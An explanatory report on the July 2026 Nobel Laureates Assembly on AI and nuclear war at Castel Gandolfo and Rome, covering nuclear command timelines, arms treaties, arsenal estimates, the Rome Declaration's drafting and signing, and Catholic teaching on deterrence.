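# The July 2026 Vatican Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, and the Rome Declaration

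## What was the Assembly, and what was the nuclear situation behind it?

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War (the Assembly) was a three-day conference on how AI affects the risk of nuclear war. It met from 14 to 16 July 2026, spending the first two days at Borgo Laudato si', part of the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo near Rome, and the third at Rome's city hall on the Capitoline Hill. Clarke reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) that more than 200 people took part, including Nobel laureates, AI researchers, nuclear weapons specialists and religious leaders. At the end, they adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), better known as the Rome Declaration. More than a dozen laureates signed it, according to Diaz-Maurin's *AI for peace* (2026). The declaration has no legal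 force, but its signatories ask governments to agree on a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command systems, eliminate nuclear weapons and coordinate a slowdown of frontier AI.

"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train these models on enormous quantities of text, images and code. A single model can write, program, analyse data and work through long tasks on its own. Missile-warning networks have traditionally run much narrower software, built for one job such as picking out a missile's track from radar returns.

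A US president facing an apparent missile attack has only minutes to respond, and this was true long before anyone proposed adding AI to the process.

### From warning to launch

Nuclear-armed states justify their weapons mainly by deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. The threat is credible only if a potential attacker expects its target to be able to strike back after being hit. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that, under Cold War doctrine, the United States had to be able to retaliate even if the Soviet Union fired first in order to deter a Soviet attack.

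For that ability, a government needs nuclear command and control as well as weapons. This consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of attack, carry orders and prevent unauthorised launch. Specialists often call it NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) estimates that the United States has about 250 separate NC3 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. They have to work at all times, including during and after an attack. The Defense Department is now replacing many of them.

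Land-based missiles from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines closer to the coast in perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). Within that time, the American procedure for responding to a warning runs as follows.

1. Sensors register the launch. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, a history of the Minuteman missile sites, gives two sources of warning: satellites whose infrared sensors detect the heat of missile engines, and coastal radars that look for missiles fired from submarines.
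2. Crews in the warning centres work out whether the signal is real and what kind of attack it shows. The North American Aerospace Defense Command, a joint US and Canadian headquarters, then informs the president.
3. Senior commanders set out the president's options and their consequences. This briefing may last less than a minute, by the estimate in *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*.
4. The president decides. Analysts whom the Congressional Research Service cites allow less than 10 minutes for this, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, allows at most 12. Advisers can counsel, but the president has sole authority, and the military must transmit and carry out the order.
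5. The order goes to the crews. Land-based missiles take about two minutes to launch and submarine-based missiles about twelve. Nobody can countermand the order afterwards if the alarm turns out to be false.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative subtracts the launch times from a 30-minute flight and gets 18 to 28 minutes for all the steps before launch. For missiles that arrive in 15 minutes, the same subtraction leaves 13 minutes before the land-based missiles must be launched. If the president took ten of those minutes to decide, three would remain for detection, assessment and briefing. Each extra minute the warning crews spend confirming an attack leaves the president one minute less to decide.

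This deadline applies only to a government that wants to fire before the attack lands. Under a launch-on-warning posture, the leader may order a launch after sensors report an attack but before any warhead arrives. US officials call their version "launch under attack". The president may also choose to wait.

The posture arose because land-based missiles sit in fixed silos that an enemy can target. Historians at the Strategic Air Command, which then ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, wrote in a 1968 history, now declassified, that firing on warning was "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos (National Security Archive, 2019). Officials in the Carter administration granted that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but objected that as a matter of policy no president should have to.

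Critics today add that most deployed US warheads are on submarines, which an attacker cannot find and destroy in a first strike. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* concludes from this that deterrence no longer depends on launching the silo missiles quickly. The argument seems right about the weapons but is weaker on the command system. The Congressional Research Service treats damage to command and control as a more important reason for haste than damage to the missiles, and a submarine that survives still needs somebody to send it an order. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the chain of command could function after an attack, which outsiders can hardly judge because the details are secret. In its defence act for fiscal year 2019, Congress asked for a study of ways to give the president more time. Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried out the study, *Presidential Decision Time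 Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, and the first worry they record is a launch on false warning.

Launch decisions measured in minutes are mostly a Russian and American problem. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that some 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert. Nearly all of them are Russian or American, with smaller French and British shares. India and Pakistan keep nearly all their warheads separate from their missiles, and China keeps the great majority of its own in storage, though SIPRI thinks that China and India may now occasionally keep a few warheads on missiles in peacetime.

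### The two treaties

Two global treaties deal with the possession of nuclear weapons, and the Rome Declaration's signatories invoke both.

The older is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy, and the five commit under Article VI to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. The article sets no deadline, so the five have been able to remain members without disarming. *Nuclear Weapons by Country* counts 191 parties. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined,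 and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Sudan, which has no nuclear weapons, also never joined.

NPT members review the treaty about every five years. The latest review conference closed on 22 May 2026, less than two months before the Assembly, and was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, called the failure another blow to the treaty's central bargain, in which most states forgo nuclear weapons on the understanding that the few that have them will move towards giving them up.

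Frustration with that bargain led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), in force since 2021. Its members may not develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, let another state station them on their territory, or help anyone else do these things. A nuclear-armed state can join after eliminating its arsenal, or join first and then destroy its weapons under a plan with a fixed deadline, but none has joined. More than 70 states are parties, none of them NATO members. The treaty binds only those who join, and it has so far had no direct effect on existing arsenals. Supporters expect it to work more slowly, by making the weapons harder to justify publicly.

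### How many weapons there are

Estimates of the world's arsenals depend on what one counts. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bomber bases. The military stockpile adds warheads in reserve that the armed forces could still use. The total inventory adds retired warheads that are waiting for dismantlement. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running estimate that the Federation of American Scientists has since updated, give these figures for the beginning of 2026:

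| State | Military stockpile | Total inventory | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | roughly stable, possibly rising |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | falling slowly |
| China | 620 | 620 | rising fastest |
| France | 290 | 370 | increase ordered in March 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | ceiling raised in 2021 |
| India | 190 | 190 | rising slightly |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | probably rising |
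| Israel | 90 | 90 | roughly stable |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | rising |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 | stockpile up, inventory down |

SIPRI and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) publish the same two totals, but their agreement is weak confirmation. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda work on both the Federation's and SIPRI's estimates, and the Monitor's publisher prepares its report in cooperation with the Federation. These are the standard figures, but they amount to one research effort, and most of the governments concerned disclose almost nothing about their arsenals.

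In the last row of the table, the total inventory is still shrinking because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they retired long ago. But the usable stockpile grew in 2025 for the ninth year running, by about 130 or 140 warheads depending on the count. SIPRI expects the total to start rising too in the coming years, as dismantlement slows and deployment speeds up.

China accounts for much of the growth. By January 2026 it had loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields in the north and was finishing 30 more silos in the mountains of the east. SIPRI thinks China could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States by about 2030. But even if China had 1,000 warheads by then, its stockpile would be only about a quarter the size of either country's today.

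The French and British plans are smaller, but they reverse a long decline. President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that he had ordered an increase in French warheads and that France would stop publishing the size of its arsenal. The British government had planned to cut its stockpile to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 it raised the ceiling to 260. In 2025 it said it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs, which would return the Royal Air Force to a nuclear role it gave up in the 1990s.

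A claim attributed to David Gross, a 2004 physics laureate and one of the best-known campaigners in this group, does not quite match these figures. Two weeks before the Assembly, he spoke at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, a yearly gathering of laureates and young scientists in Germany. By the organisers' account, he said that about 70,000 nuclear weapons were deployed at the end of the Cold War and that arms control treaties had since cut the number by a factor of seven. Kristensen and colleagues put the peak at about 70,300 in 1986, some years before the Cold War ended, and their figure is the total inventory, including weapons in storage. That total has since fallen by a factor of not quite six. The reduction reaches seven only if the 1986 inventory is compared with today's military stockpile. The wording is the press office's paraphrase, so the error may not be Gross's own. It does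 not affect the broader point that the world made very deep cuts, most of them in the 1990s, and has stopped making them.

### The end of New START

Gross also warned at Lindau that Russia and the United States are no longer bound by arms control treaties. Their New START treaty, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads and 700 deployed launchers, but it expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that no treaty now caps the two largest arsenals, for the first time since 1972.

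The treaty had been failing for some time. In early 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation and tied its return to the United States ending its support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States did the same. The US State Department still found no large-scale Russian breach of the limits, though it thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits informally for another year. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, as Liang recounts in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). A few days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

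The American case for letting the treaty lapse is mostly about China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued in *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control* that the Chinese build-up had made two-party treaties obsolete and that the United States could soon face two nuclear peers. SIPRI's figures support him on the speed of the build-up but less on "peers", since China's stockpile is still about a sixth of the American one. The Chinese government uses that gap to justify staying out of talks, and its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said in February that Russia and the United States must cut first. The United States demands a three-way treaty and China refuses to take part, so there is nothing to negotiate, at least for now.

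Without a cap, both countries could add warheads to their existing launchers, which carry fewer than they can hold. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could raise its land-based force from 400 warheads to as many as 800, realistically add 400 to 500 on submarines over many months, and load up to 800 weapons onto bombers, beginning within days or weeks. Russia has comparable room to expand. If both went to the maximum, their deployed forces could nearly double. The Federation considers that highly unlikely, given the cost and the shortage of trained people, and expects gradual increases instead. The loss of information may matter sooner, because without data exchanges, planners on each side have to guess at the other's forces and tend to assume the worst.

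The position had barely changed by the end of the year. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reuters reported that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball called the result useful but woefully insufficient. He noted that the same three governments, with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

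## Who organised the Assembly, who came and what did they do?

Two groups campaigning against nuclear weapons proposed the Assembly, and a Catholic foundation did much of the organising. One group was International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of doctors' organisations that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. The other was the circle of laureates and nuclear experts behind a similar conference in Chicago in July 2025, which the physics laureates Brian Schmidt and David Gross initiated, according to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). According to IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the next meeting was held at the Vatican because the Catholic Church favours abolishing nuclear weapons and Pope Leo XIV had just called for guardrails on AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his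 first encyclical (a formal teaching letter).

Schmidt had a more practical reason. He thought he might reach a million people while the Pope could reach two billion, and he doubted that anyone else could have brought together such a mixed group. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) took the remark from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

The Domus Communis Foundation, whose president is Cardinal Silvano Maria Tomasi, served as the general secretariat (Independent Catholic News, *World experts to discuss peace and AI at Castel Gandolfo*). Taboada and Torres Fonseca (2026), in *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration*, call it the main organiser. This is compatible with IPPNW's account, since the campaigners could have had the idea and left the foundation to carry it out. The Pugwash Conferences, a network of scientists that won the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on disarmament,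 was an organising partner. It also held its own workshop on 13 July, the day before the Assembly opened.

Independent Catholic News lists the other promoters without saying what each one gave:

- the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Yunus Centre, which both grew out of the work of peace laureates;
- the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital;
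- two Catholic universities, Notre Dame and the Catholic University of America;
- Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist movement with a long record of campaigning against nuclear weapons;
- the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

The *Bulletin* therefore reported on an event it had helped to sponsor. Much of the remaining coverage came from Vatican News or Catholic outlets that reused its copy, so several reports that agree may come from one press release.

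The Vatican provided the venue for the first two days and many of the speakers. Cardinal Fabio Baggio, director general of the Centre for Higher Education at Borgo Laudato si', welcomed the participants. He also helps lead the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Vatican department that deals with justice and peace. The city of Rome provided the hall for the third day.

The organisers described the event in different ways. *Vatican hosts 200+ Nobel laureates, scholars for global AI security summit* (Adibuah, 2026) reported that Alessio Pecorario, who founded Domus Communis, said the conference was about governing AI. By governance he meant business, religious and academic leaders working together to keep human beings in control, and he said explicitly that he did not mean bureaucracy. IPPNW put the abolition of nuclear weapons first. Its board chair, Ruth Mitchell, argued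 that states are already building AI into their nuclear systems, that nobody can reverse this, and that the weapons must therefore be abolished. Her claim that nobody can reverse the process is open to question, because the participants went on to ask for a treaty against reckless integration, which makes sense only if governments can still decide how far the process goes.

### The first two days

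The Assembly opened on 14 July with a session on the encyclical. *Nobel laureates, experts discuss nuclear war and AI at Borgo Laudato Si* (de Carvalho, 2026) reports Baggio's complaint that innovation often moves faster than reflection. Tomasi told the participants that they had come not only to analyse risks but also to show that dialogue was still possible and that humanity could still govern its own future. According to Salesian Bulletin's *War and AI* (2026), he also said that the language of deterrence once again dominated international relations, that leaders were again making nuclear threats openly and that the arms control system had weakened.

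Cardinal Ángel Fernández Artime, who helps lead the Vatican department for religious orders, then summarised the encyclical. The first laureate de Carvalho quotes is Juan Manuel Santos, the former Colombian president who won the peace prize in 2016. Santos welcomed the Pope's call to "disarm" AI and said that without effective governance it would be difficult, even impossible, to make the technology a force for good. Muhammad Yunus, the Bangladeshi economist who pioneered microcredit, argued that one civilisation is ending and another beginning, and that young people should help shape the new one.

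Karen Hallberg, the Argentine physicist who is Pugwash's secretary general, gave a keynote comparing the present with the dawn of the nuclear age. In an interview with Dumont (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, she said that AI resembles nuclear fission in having both civilian and military uses, and that it could help inspectors monitor whether states keep their international commitments. She worried about letting algorithms into nuclear command and control, for example to analyse satellite images, interpret a military situation or contribute to a decision. These uses all come before the order to launch, so a rule that only kept machines from giving that order would not cover them. Hallberg therefore asked governments to apply the precautionary principle, which means acting before there is proof of harm.

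Yoshiyuki Nagaoka of Soka Gakkai told Dumont that AI is not inherently dangerous and that everything depends on how people choose to use it. He saw education and critical thinking as the best safeguards. Fernández Artime similarly said that the problem was the direction people give to technology, but Tomasi cited the Pope's view that technology is never morally neutral. Dumont found that the speakers broadly agreed on the need for safeguards, but their positions can lead to different policies. Training and conscience might be enough if the danger lies mainly in the user. Hallberg's examples suggest they would not be, because a well-meaning officer with only a few minutes to decide could still receive a wrong assessment from a machine.

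In the later sessions, speakers discussed how vulnerable nuclear weapons have made humanity, how technology could serve people, what happens when AI escapes human control, and the moral problems AI raises in war. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, spoke on the first day, as did researchers from the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind. De Carvalho says only that they offered different perspectives. The technology panel included Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, and Tatsujiro Suzuki, a Japanese expert on nuclear energy and disarmament. Both belong to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), which campaigns to reduce nuclear risks.

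ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* gives the line-up of the panel on war. Erskine, a scholar of international relations at the Australian National University, appeared with four others:

- Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian ambassador who has worked for many years on disarmament;
- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a well-known critic of current AI systems;
- Emelia Probasco, a researcher on military AI;
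- Jody Williams, who won the 1997 peace prize for the campaign to ban landmines.

Erskine drew on research funded by the defence ministry on how AI changes a state's initial decision to use force. Much of the public debate on military AI is about autonomous weapons, which select targets in a war that has already begun. A decision to launch nuclear weapons is closer to Erskine's subject because it may start a war.

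Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* reports that participants wanted meaningful human control but repeatedly found it hard to define at a time when AI also affects the information on which people base their judgements. They also discussed escalation at "machine speed", a crisis in which automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene.

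### How they wrote the declaration

Between the panels, the participants met behind closed doors. Independent Catholic News had said they would hold a dialogue in the style of a conclave, the sealed meeting in which cardinals elect a pope, but they split into working groups. Erskine's group, on "A New Architecture of Global Responsibility", discussed world governance, AI regulation, international law and the prospects for talks between the United States, Russia and China. On the second day, Kathpress' *Nobelpreisträger arbeiten an neuer Erklärung zu KI und Frieden* listed democracy, economic inequality and the "digital commons" (data and software open to everyone) among the topics being discussed.

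Some of this work can be traced in the final text. The participants ask for a digital commons and for new "institutional pathways" to govern AI, a theme of Erskine's group. They also ask the nuclear-armed states in general to resume negotiations, without mentioning talks between the United States, Russia and China by name.

The organisers, though, seem to have arrived with at least part of a draft, whose subject the delegates then narrowed. Clarke quotes a sentence from the organisers' preparatory materials warning that, in the middle of a worsening nuclear arms race, "we are embarking on an equally dangerous AI race". The same sentence appears in the declaration's preamble. The organisers had also announced a longer title that included autonomous weapons, "new digital protocols" and "emerging models of digital development". The adopted text has a shorter title and contains nothing about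 autonomous weapons. Because the sessions were closed, outsiders cannot tell who argued for which passage or what the delegates rejected.

The text changed slightly after its release. In the version that the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly first released, the participants ask nuclear-armed states to "strengthen strategic stability", meaning a balance in which neither side gains by striking first. That clause is missing from the version on the website of the Elders, a group of former leaders to which Santos belongs. The Elders' version also corrects a misspelling of *Magnifica Humanitas*, so it is probably the later one. Some people who want to abolish nuclear weapons dislike the concept of strategic stability because it comes from the theory of deterrence, but the edit may have been purely stylistic.

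### The signing

On 16 July the participants moved to the Senatorial Palace on the Capitoline Hill, where Rome's mayor, Roberto Gualtieri, greeted them. *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI* (Castellano Lubov, 2026) gives the fullest account of the speeches.

Daniel Holz, an astrophysicist who founded the Existential Risk Laboratory in Chicago, spoke after the mayor. He said the world was in a time of unprecedented danger, but that people could do plenty to make themselves safer from both nuclear weapons and AI. At the press conference afterwards he was gloomier about AI, saying that nobody understands it and that it is developing faster than people can comprehend.

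Cardinal Baldassare Reina, who runs the Diocese of Rome on the Pope's behalf, said that no machine or algorithm should be "at the center of decisions" on which humanity's survival depends. He presented this as the declaration's message, but his statement goes further than the text. The Rome Declaration says that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons, and it opposes "reckless" integration of AI into command systems. This wording would still allow a government to use AI for warning or analysis, which Reina's statement, taken literally, might rule out.

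Gross rated the danger from nuclear weapons much higher than he would have 30 years ago. He conceded that the declaration's suggestions were simple and familiar, but he was counting on public pressure to make the difference. Mares, in *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a 'clarion call'*, quotes him as saying that young people would be "marching in the streets" again if they knew how dangerous the situation was. The organisers seem to share his approach, since Pugwash lists public awareness as one of the Assembly's two purposes, and the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Sign the Rome Declaration on AI & Nuclear Weapons* invites anyone to sign it.

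Ressa and several other laureates spent much of the press conference praising the encyclical. Ressa said that scientists were now coming together with faith. Arthur McDonald, a Canadian physicist who won the 2015 Nobel Prize in Physics, called the encyclical "a document for humanity". James Muller, a cardiologist who co-founded IPPNW, particularly praised its criticism of nuclear deterrence.

Muller also called for renewed dialogue between the United States and Russia, on the grounds that they hold 90% of the world's nuclear weapons and no longer have an arms control treaty. The familiar 90% figure is slightly out of date. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the two countries held about 86% at the start of 2026.

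### How many laureates, and which companies?

Most accounts report more than 200 participants, while Mares reports about 200. The number of laureates is less clear. The organisers announced 30 beforehand, and several outlets repeated that figure afterwards. Taboada and Torres Fonseca report more than 30, while Mares, who was at the press conference, reports more than two dozen. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) refers to "30 Nobel Laureates and Nobel-laureate organizations", which probably explains the difference. At least three prize-winning organisations (IPPNW, Pugwash and Amnesty International) sent their leaders or founders. If the 30 includes these organisations, no more than 27 individual laureates attended, which fits Mares's count.

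Fewer laureates signed, or at least fewer signed in public. Diaz-Maurin's report in the *Bulletin* puts the number at over a dozen, while Angelus News reports that more than 200 academics, innovators and laureates signed. Most likely, the whole gathering adopted the text and a smaller group of laureates signed it at the ceremony. The first released version describes the text as "adopted by the participants" and has no list of signatories. Individual reports confirm the signatures of Schmidt, Santos and Denis Mukwege, the Congolese surgeon who shared the 2018 peace prize.

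Salesian Bulletin also mentions 30 former heads of state and government, which looks like a copying mistake. The advance announcement gives the number 30 for both the laureates and the universities, but gives no number for the former leaders. The former leaders named in the reports are Santos; Yunus, who led Bangladesh's interim government; and Romano Prodi, a former prime minister of Italy.

The advance publicity named four AI companies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Aaru, a start-up that uses AI agents to simulate how groups of people behave. DeepMind and Anthropic were certainly represented, because de Carvalho reports that their researchers spoke. Mares lists those two and Aaru but not OpenAI, though she introduces the list with "including", so she does not claim that OpenAI stayed away. Aleteia and Salesian Bulletin include OpenAI but appear to be repeating the announcement.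 Clarke's September article is better evidence, because it drew on reporting by Daryl Kimball in Rome and lists OpenAI's experts among the participants. OpenAI probably sent someone, but none of these reports identifies the person or describes what they argued. Sending a researcher to the conference also does not commit a company to the resulting declaration, especially its call for a slowdown.

### Who was missing?

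No nuclear-armed state appears to have sent an official delegation. Apart from Rome's mayor, who was there as host, the politicians on the published lists had all left national office. Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat, was a partial exception, but Austria has no nuclear weapons and has long campaigned against them. None of the named speakers operates early-warning systems, plans nuclear strikes or buys software for command centres, although people in those jobs would have to carry out most of the declaration's requests.

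Citizens of nuclear-armed states came in a private or academic capacity. A member of the Russian Academy of Sciences took part, which disarmament advocates welcomed. Manpreet Sethi, an Indian specialist in nuclear strategy, spoke on a panel. The advance list of institutions included Tsinghua University in Beijing, the only one from mainland China among the 20 that Independent Catholic News names. Such scholars can sometimes pass ideas on to their governments, but they cannot make promises on their behalf.

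The four companies in the publicity are all American or American-owned. Chinese developers make the strongest AI models that anyone can download, and a coordinated slowdown would need their cooperation too.

### Did Pope Leo meet the participants?

According to a press release from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings two weeks earlier, the participants were expected to hold discussions with the Pope. He was staying nearby at Castel Gandolfo from 5 to 27 July (Angelus News), and on 11 July he welcomed guests to a meal in the same gardens (Leo XIV, 2026, *Lunch with the Pope*).

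Pope Leo, however, does not seem to have formally met the participants. Vatican News covered both the opening and the signing and quoted several cardinals at length, but it did not mention an appearance by the Pope, which its reporters would hardly have left out. When Leo received the participants of another Borgo Laudato si' conference on 19 June, the Vatican released the text of his greeting (Holy See Press Office, *Audience with the Participants in the 'Borgo Laudato Si' Dialogues*, 2026). He may still have spoken privately with some of the laureates in July.

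The Pope did meet a group of Nobel laureates later in the year, at a different event with a similar name. On 2 December, in *Partecipanti al Summit dei Premi Nobel per la Pace*, Leo XIV (2026) addressed the twentieth World Summit of Nobel Peace Laureates, whose theme was "AI Journey for Peace". Taboada and Torres Fonseca had mistakenly used that summit's name for the July Assembly. The Pope encouraged the laureates to work for the responsible development of AI and to keep seeking an "unarmed and disarming" peace, the phrase the Assembly had borrowed from him for its declaration. He did not mention the Assembly or its declaration.

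## What had the Catholic Church said about nuclear weapons and AI?

Popes have called for a ban on nuclear weapons since 1963, but for decades they also accepted that a country might temporarily keep some to deter an attack. Francis, who was pope from 2013 to 2025, withdrew that acceptance in 2017. The Church's teaching on AI is much more recent. Leo XIV discussed war and AI together in *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he presented less than two months before the Assembly met.

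An encyclical has much more authority than a speech, and a speech has more than a remark to reporters. The Catechism, the official summary of Catholic belief, usually includes a teaching once the Church regards it as settled. The strongest papal statements on nuclear weapons come from speeches, so Catholics have some room to argue about how binding they are.

### How the Church came to tolerate deterrence

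In his encyclical *Pacem in Terris* (1963), published six months after the Cuban missile crisis, John XXIII asked governments to end the arms race, reduce their stockpiles equally and simultaneously, and ban nuclear weapons. He granted that the power of these weapons acts as a deterrent, but feared that continued testing would endanger life on earth.

Two years later, the bishops at the Second Vatican Council condemned any act of war that indiscriminately destroys whole cities with their people. Deterrence as the superpowers practised it included a threat to do exactly that. Catholic moral theology judges people partly by what they intend, so a government that sincerely plans to destroy a city if attacked may already be doing wrong, even if no one ever attacks it. The Council did not settle the matter. The Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *Introduction to Texts of the Catholic Church* stresses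 that the bishops saw deterrence as bringing only "peace of a sort", not as a true path to peace.

In October 1981 the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, the Vatican's scientific body, brought 14 specialists to Rome to consider what doctors could do after a nuclear attack. John Paul II, who became pope in 1978, sent their findings to the United Nations with his *Letter of His Holiness John Paul II to H.E. Ismat T. Kittani* (1981). The specialists used an official estimate that a one-megaton explosion over a city of about two million people would kill 250,000 and severely injure 500,000. Of 18,000 hospital beds in and around the city, at most 5,000 would remain more or less undamaged, enough for 1% of the injured.

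To show how much care one patient might need, they described a 20-year-old man burned in a car accident. A Boston hospital gave him 140 litres of plasma and operated six times, but he died on the 33rd day. They concluded that medicine could offer nothing after a nuclear war and that prevention was the only remedy. They disclaimed expertise in security policy, however, and their findings did not settle whether deterrence was a good way to prevent a war. In a letter to scientists meeting at Erice in Sicily, John Paul II (1982) recalled that he had sent members of the Academy to the capitals of some nuclear-armed states to present the results.

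He gave his own answer on deterrence in June 1982, in his *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly* (1982). He wrote that "in current conditions" deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable", provided that it rested on a balance between the two sides and was a step towards progressive disarmament, never an end in itself. He called even this a "minimum" with which nobody should be satisfied, because it was always open to "the real danger of explosion". Earlier in the message he had questioned the stability of such a balance, quoting Paul VI's warning that a balance of power tempts each side to seek a margin of superiority, for fear of falling behind.

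The message got little attention at first. Cardinal Agostino Casaroli read it in New York on a hot Friday, and Crisis Magazine's *The Pope, the Press and Nuclear Deterrence* complains that the press gallery was almost empty. But the message set the standard Catholic position for the next 35 years.

In September 1982 the Academy called a larger meeting in Rome. Presidents or representatives of 36 national science academies came, according to Crisis Magazine's *Statement by Religious Leaders*. The American and Soviet academies both later sent people to explain the result. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Declaration on Prevention of Nuclear War* (1982) asked every country to promise never to use nuclear weapons first and to reduce the chance of a war by accident, miscalculation or irrational action. It called for eventual complete nuclear disarmament and held that, until then, the weapons'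 only purpose should be to deter nuclear war, a view close to the Pope's.

Like the 2026 Assembly, the 1982 meeting brought scientists together under Catholic auspices to address governments, religious leaders and the public. But the scientists in 1982 represented their national academies, which gave them some official standing on both sides of the Cold War. The Assembly had much less official standing.

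*The Challenge of Peace* (1983), by the US National Conference of Catholic Bishops, then turned the Pope's conditions into tests for nuclear policy. A deterrent could exist only to stop others from using nuclear weapons, so plans for fighting a long nuclear war were unacceptable. A country could have enough weapons to deter but could not seek superiority, and it had to treat deterrence as a step towards disarmament.

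In 1998 a group of American bishops decided that their government had failed tests like these. In a statement circulated as *75 U.S. Catholic Bishops*, they recalled that they had accepted deterrence only as an interim measure and objected that it had since become permanent.

### What changed between 1982 and 2017

The Vatican moved in the same direction more slowly. In 2005 its envoy to the United Nations, Archbishop Celestino Migliore, said that the Holy See had never accepted deterrence as a permanent measure. In his peace message for 2006, Benedict XVI called it "completely fallacious" for governments to count on nuclear arms for security. Arms Control Today's *Pope Francis Condemns Possession of Nuclear Weapons* reports that Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, later a cardinal and one of the Assembly's organisers, told a conference in Vienna in December 2014 that relying on deterrence had made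 the world less secure.

The Holy See made its legal commitment before Francis gave his best-known speech on the subject. Archbishop Paul Gallagher signed and ratified the TPNW in New York on 20 September 2017, the day it opened for signature, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Signing and ratification by the Holy See* (2017). *Holy See*, a profile by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), lists it as the joint first state to ratify. The Vatican had no nuclear weapons to give up. But the treaty bans possession and threats as well as use, so by ratifying it the Holy See legally rejected nuclear deterrence, which John Paul II had considered morally tolerable.

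Seven weeks later, Francis told a disarmament conference at the Vatican, whose participants included Nobel laureates, that the threat to use nuclear weapons, "as well as their very possession, is to be firmly condemned" (*Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium*, 2017). He pointed to the humanitarian and environmental effects of any use, the risk of an accidental detonation, and the fear these weapons create well beyond the countries in conflict. He said they give only "a false sense of security" and that spending on them pushes work on poverty, health care and education into second place. *Pope Condemns Having Nuclear Weapons* (Davenport, 2017) reported that Francis had not firmly condemned possession before.

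| | John Paul II, 1982 | Francis, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Possession for deterrence | acceptable for the time being | condemned |
| Threat of use | tolerated as part of deterrence | condemned |
| Conditions | a balance of forces and progress towards disarmament | none |
| Danger of disaster | a reason not to settle for deterrence | a reason to condemn possession |
| Final aim | complete disarmament | complete disarmament |

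The final aim had not changed since 1963. What changed was the Church's view of how governments may behave until they reach it.

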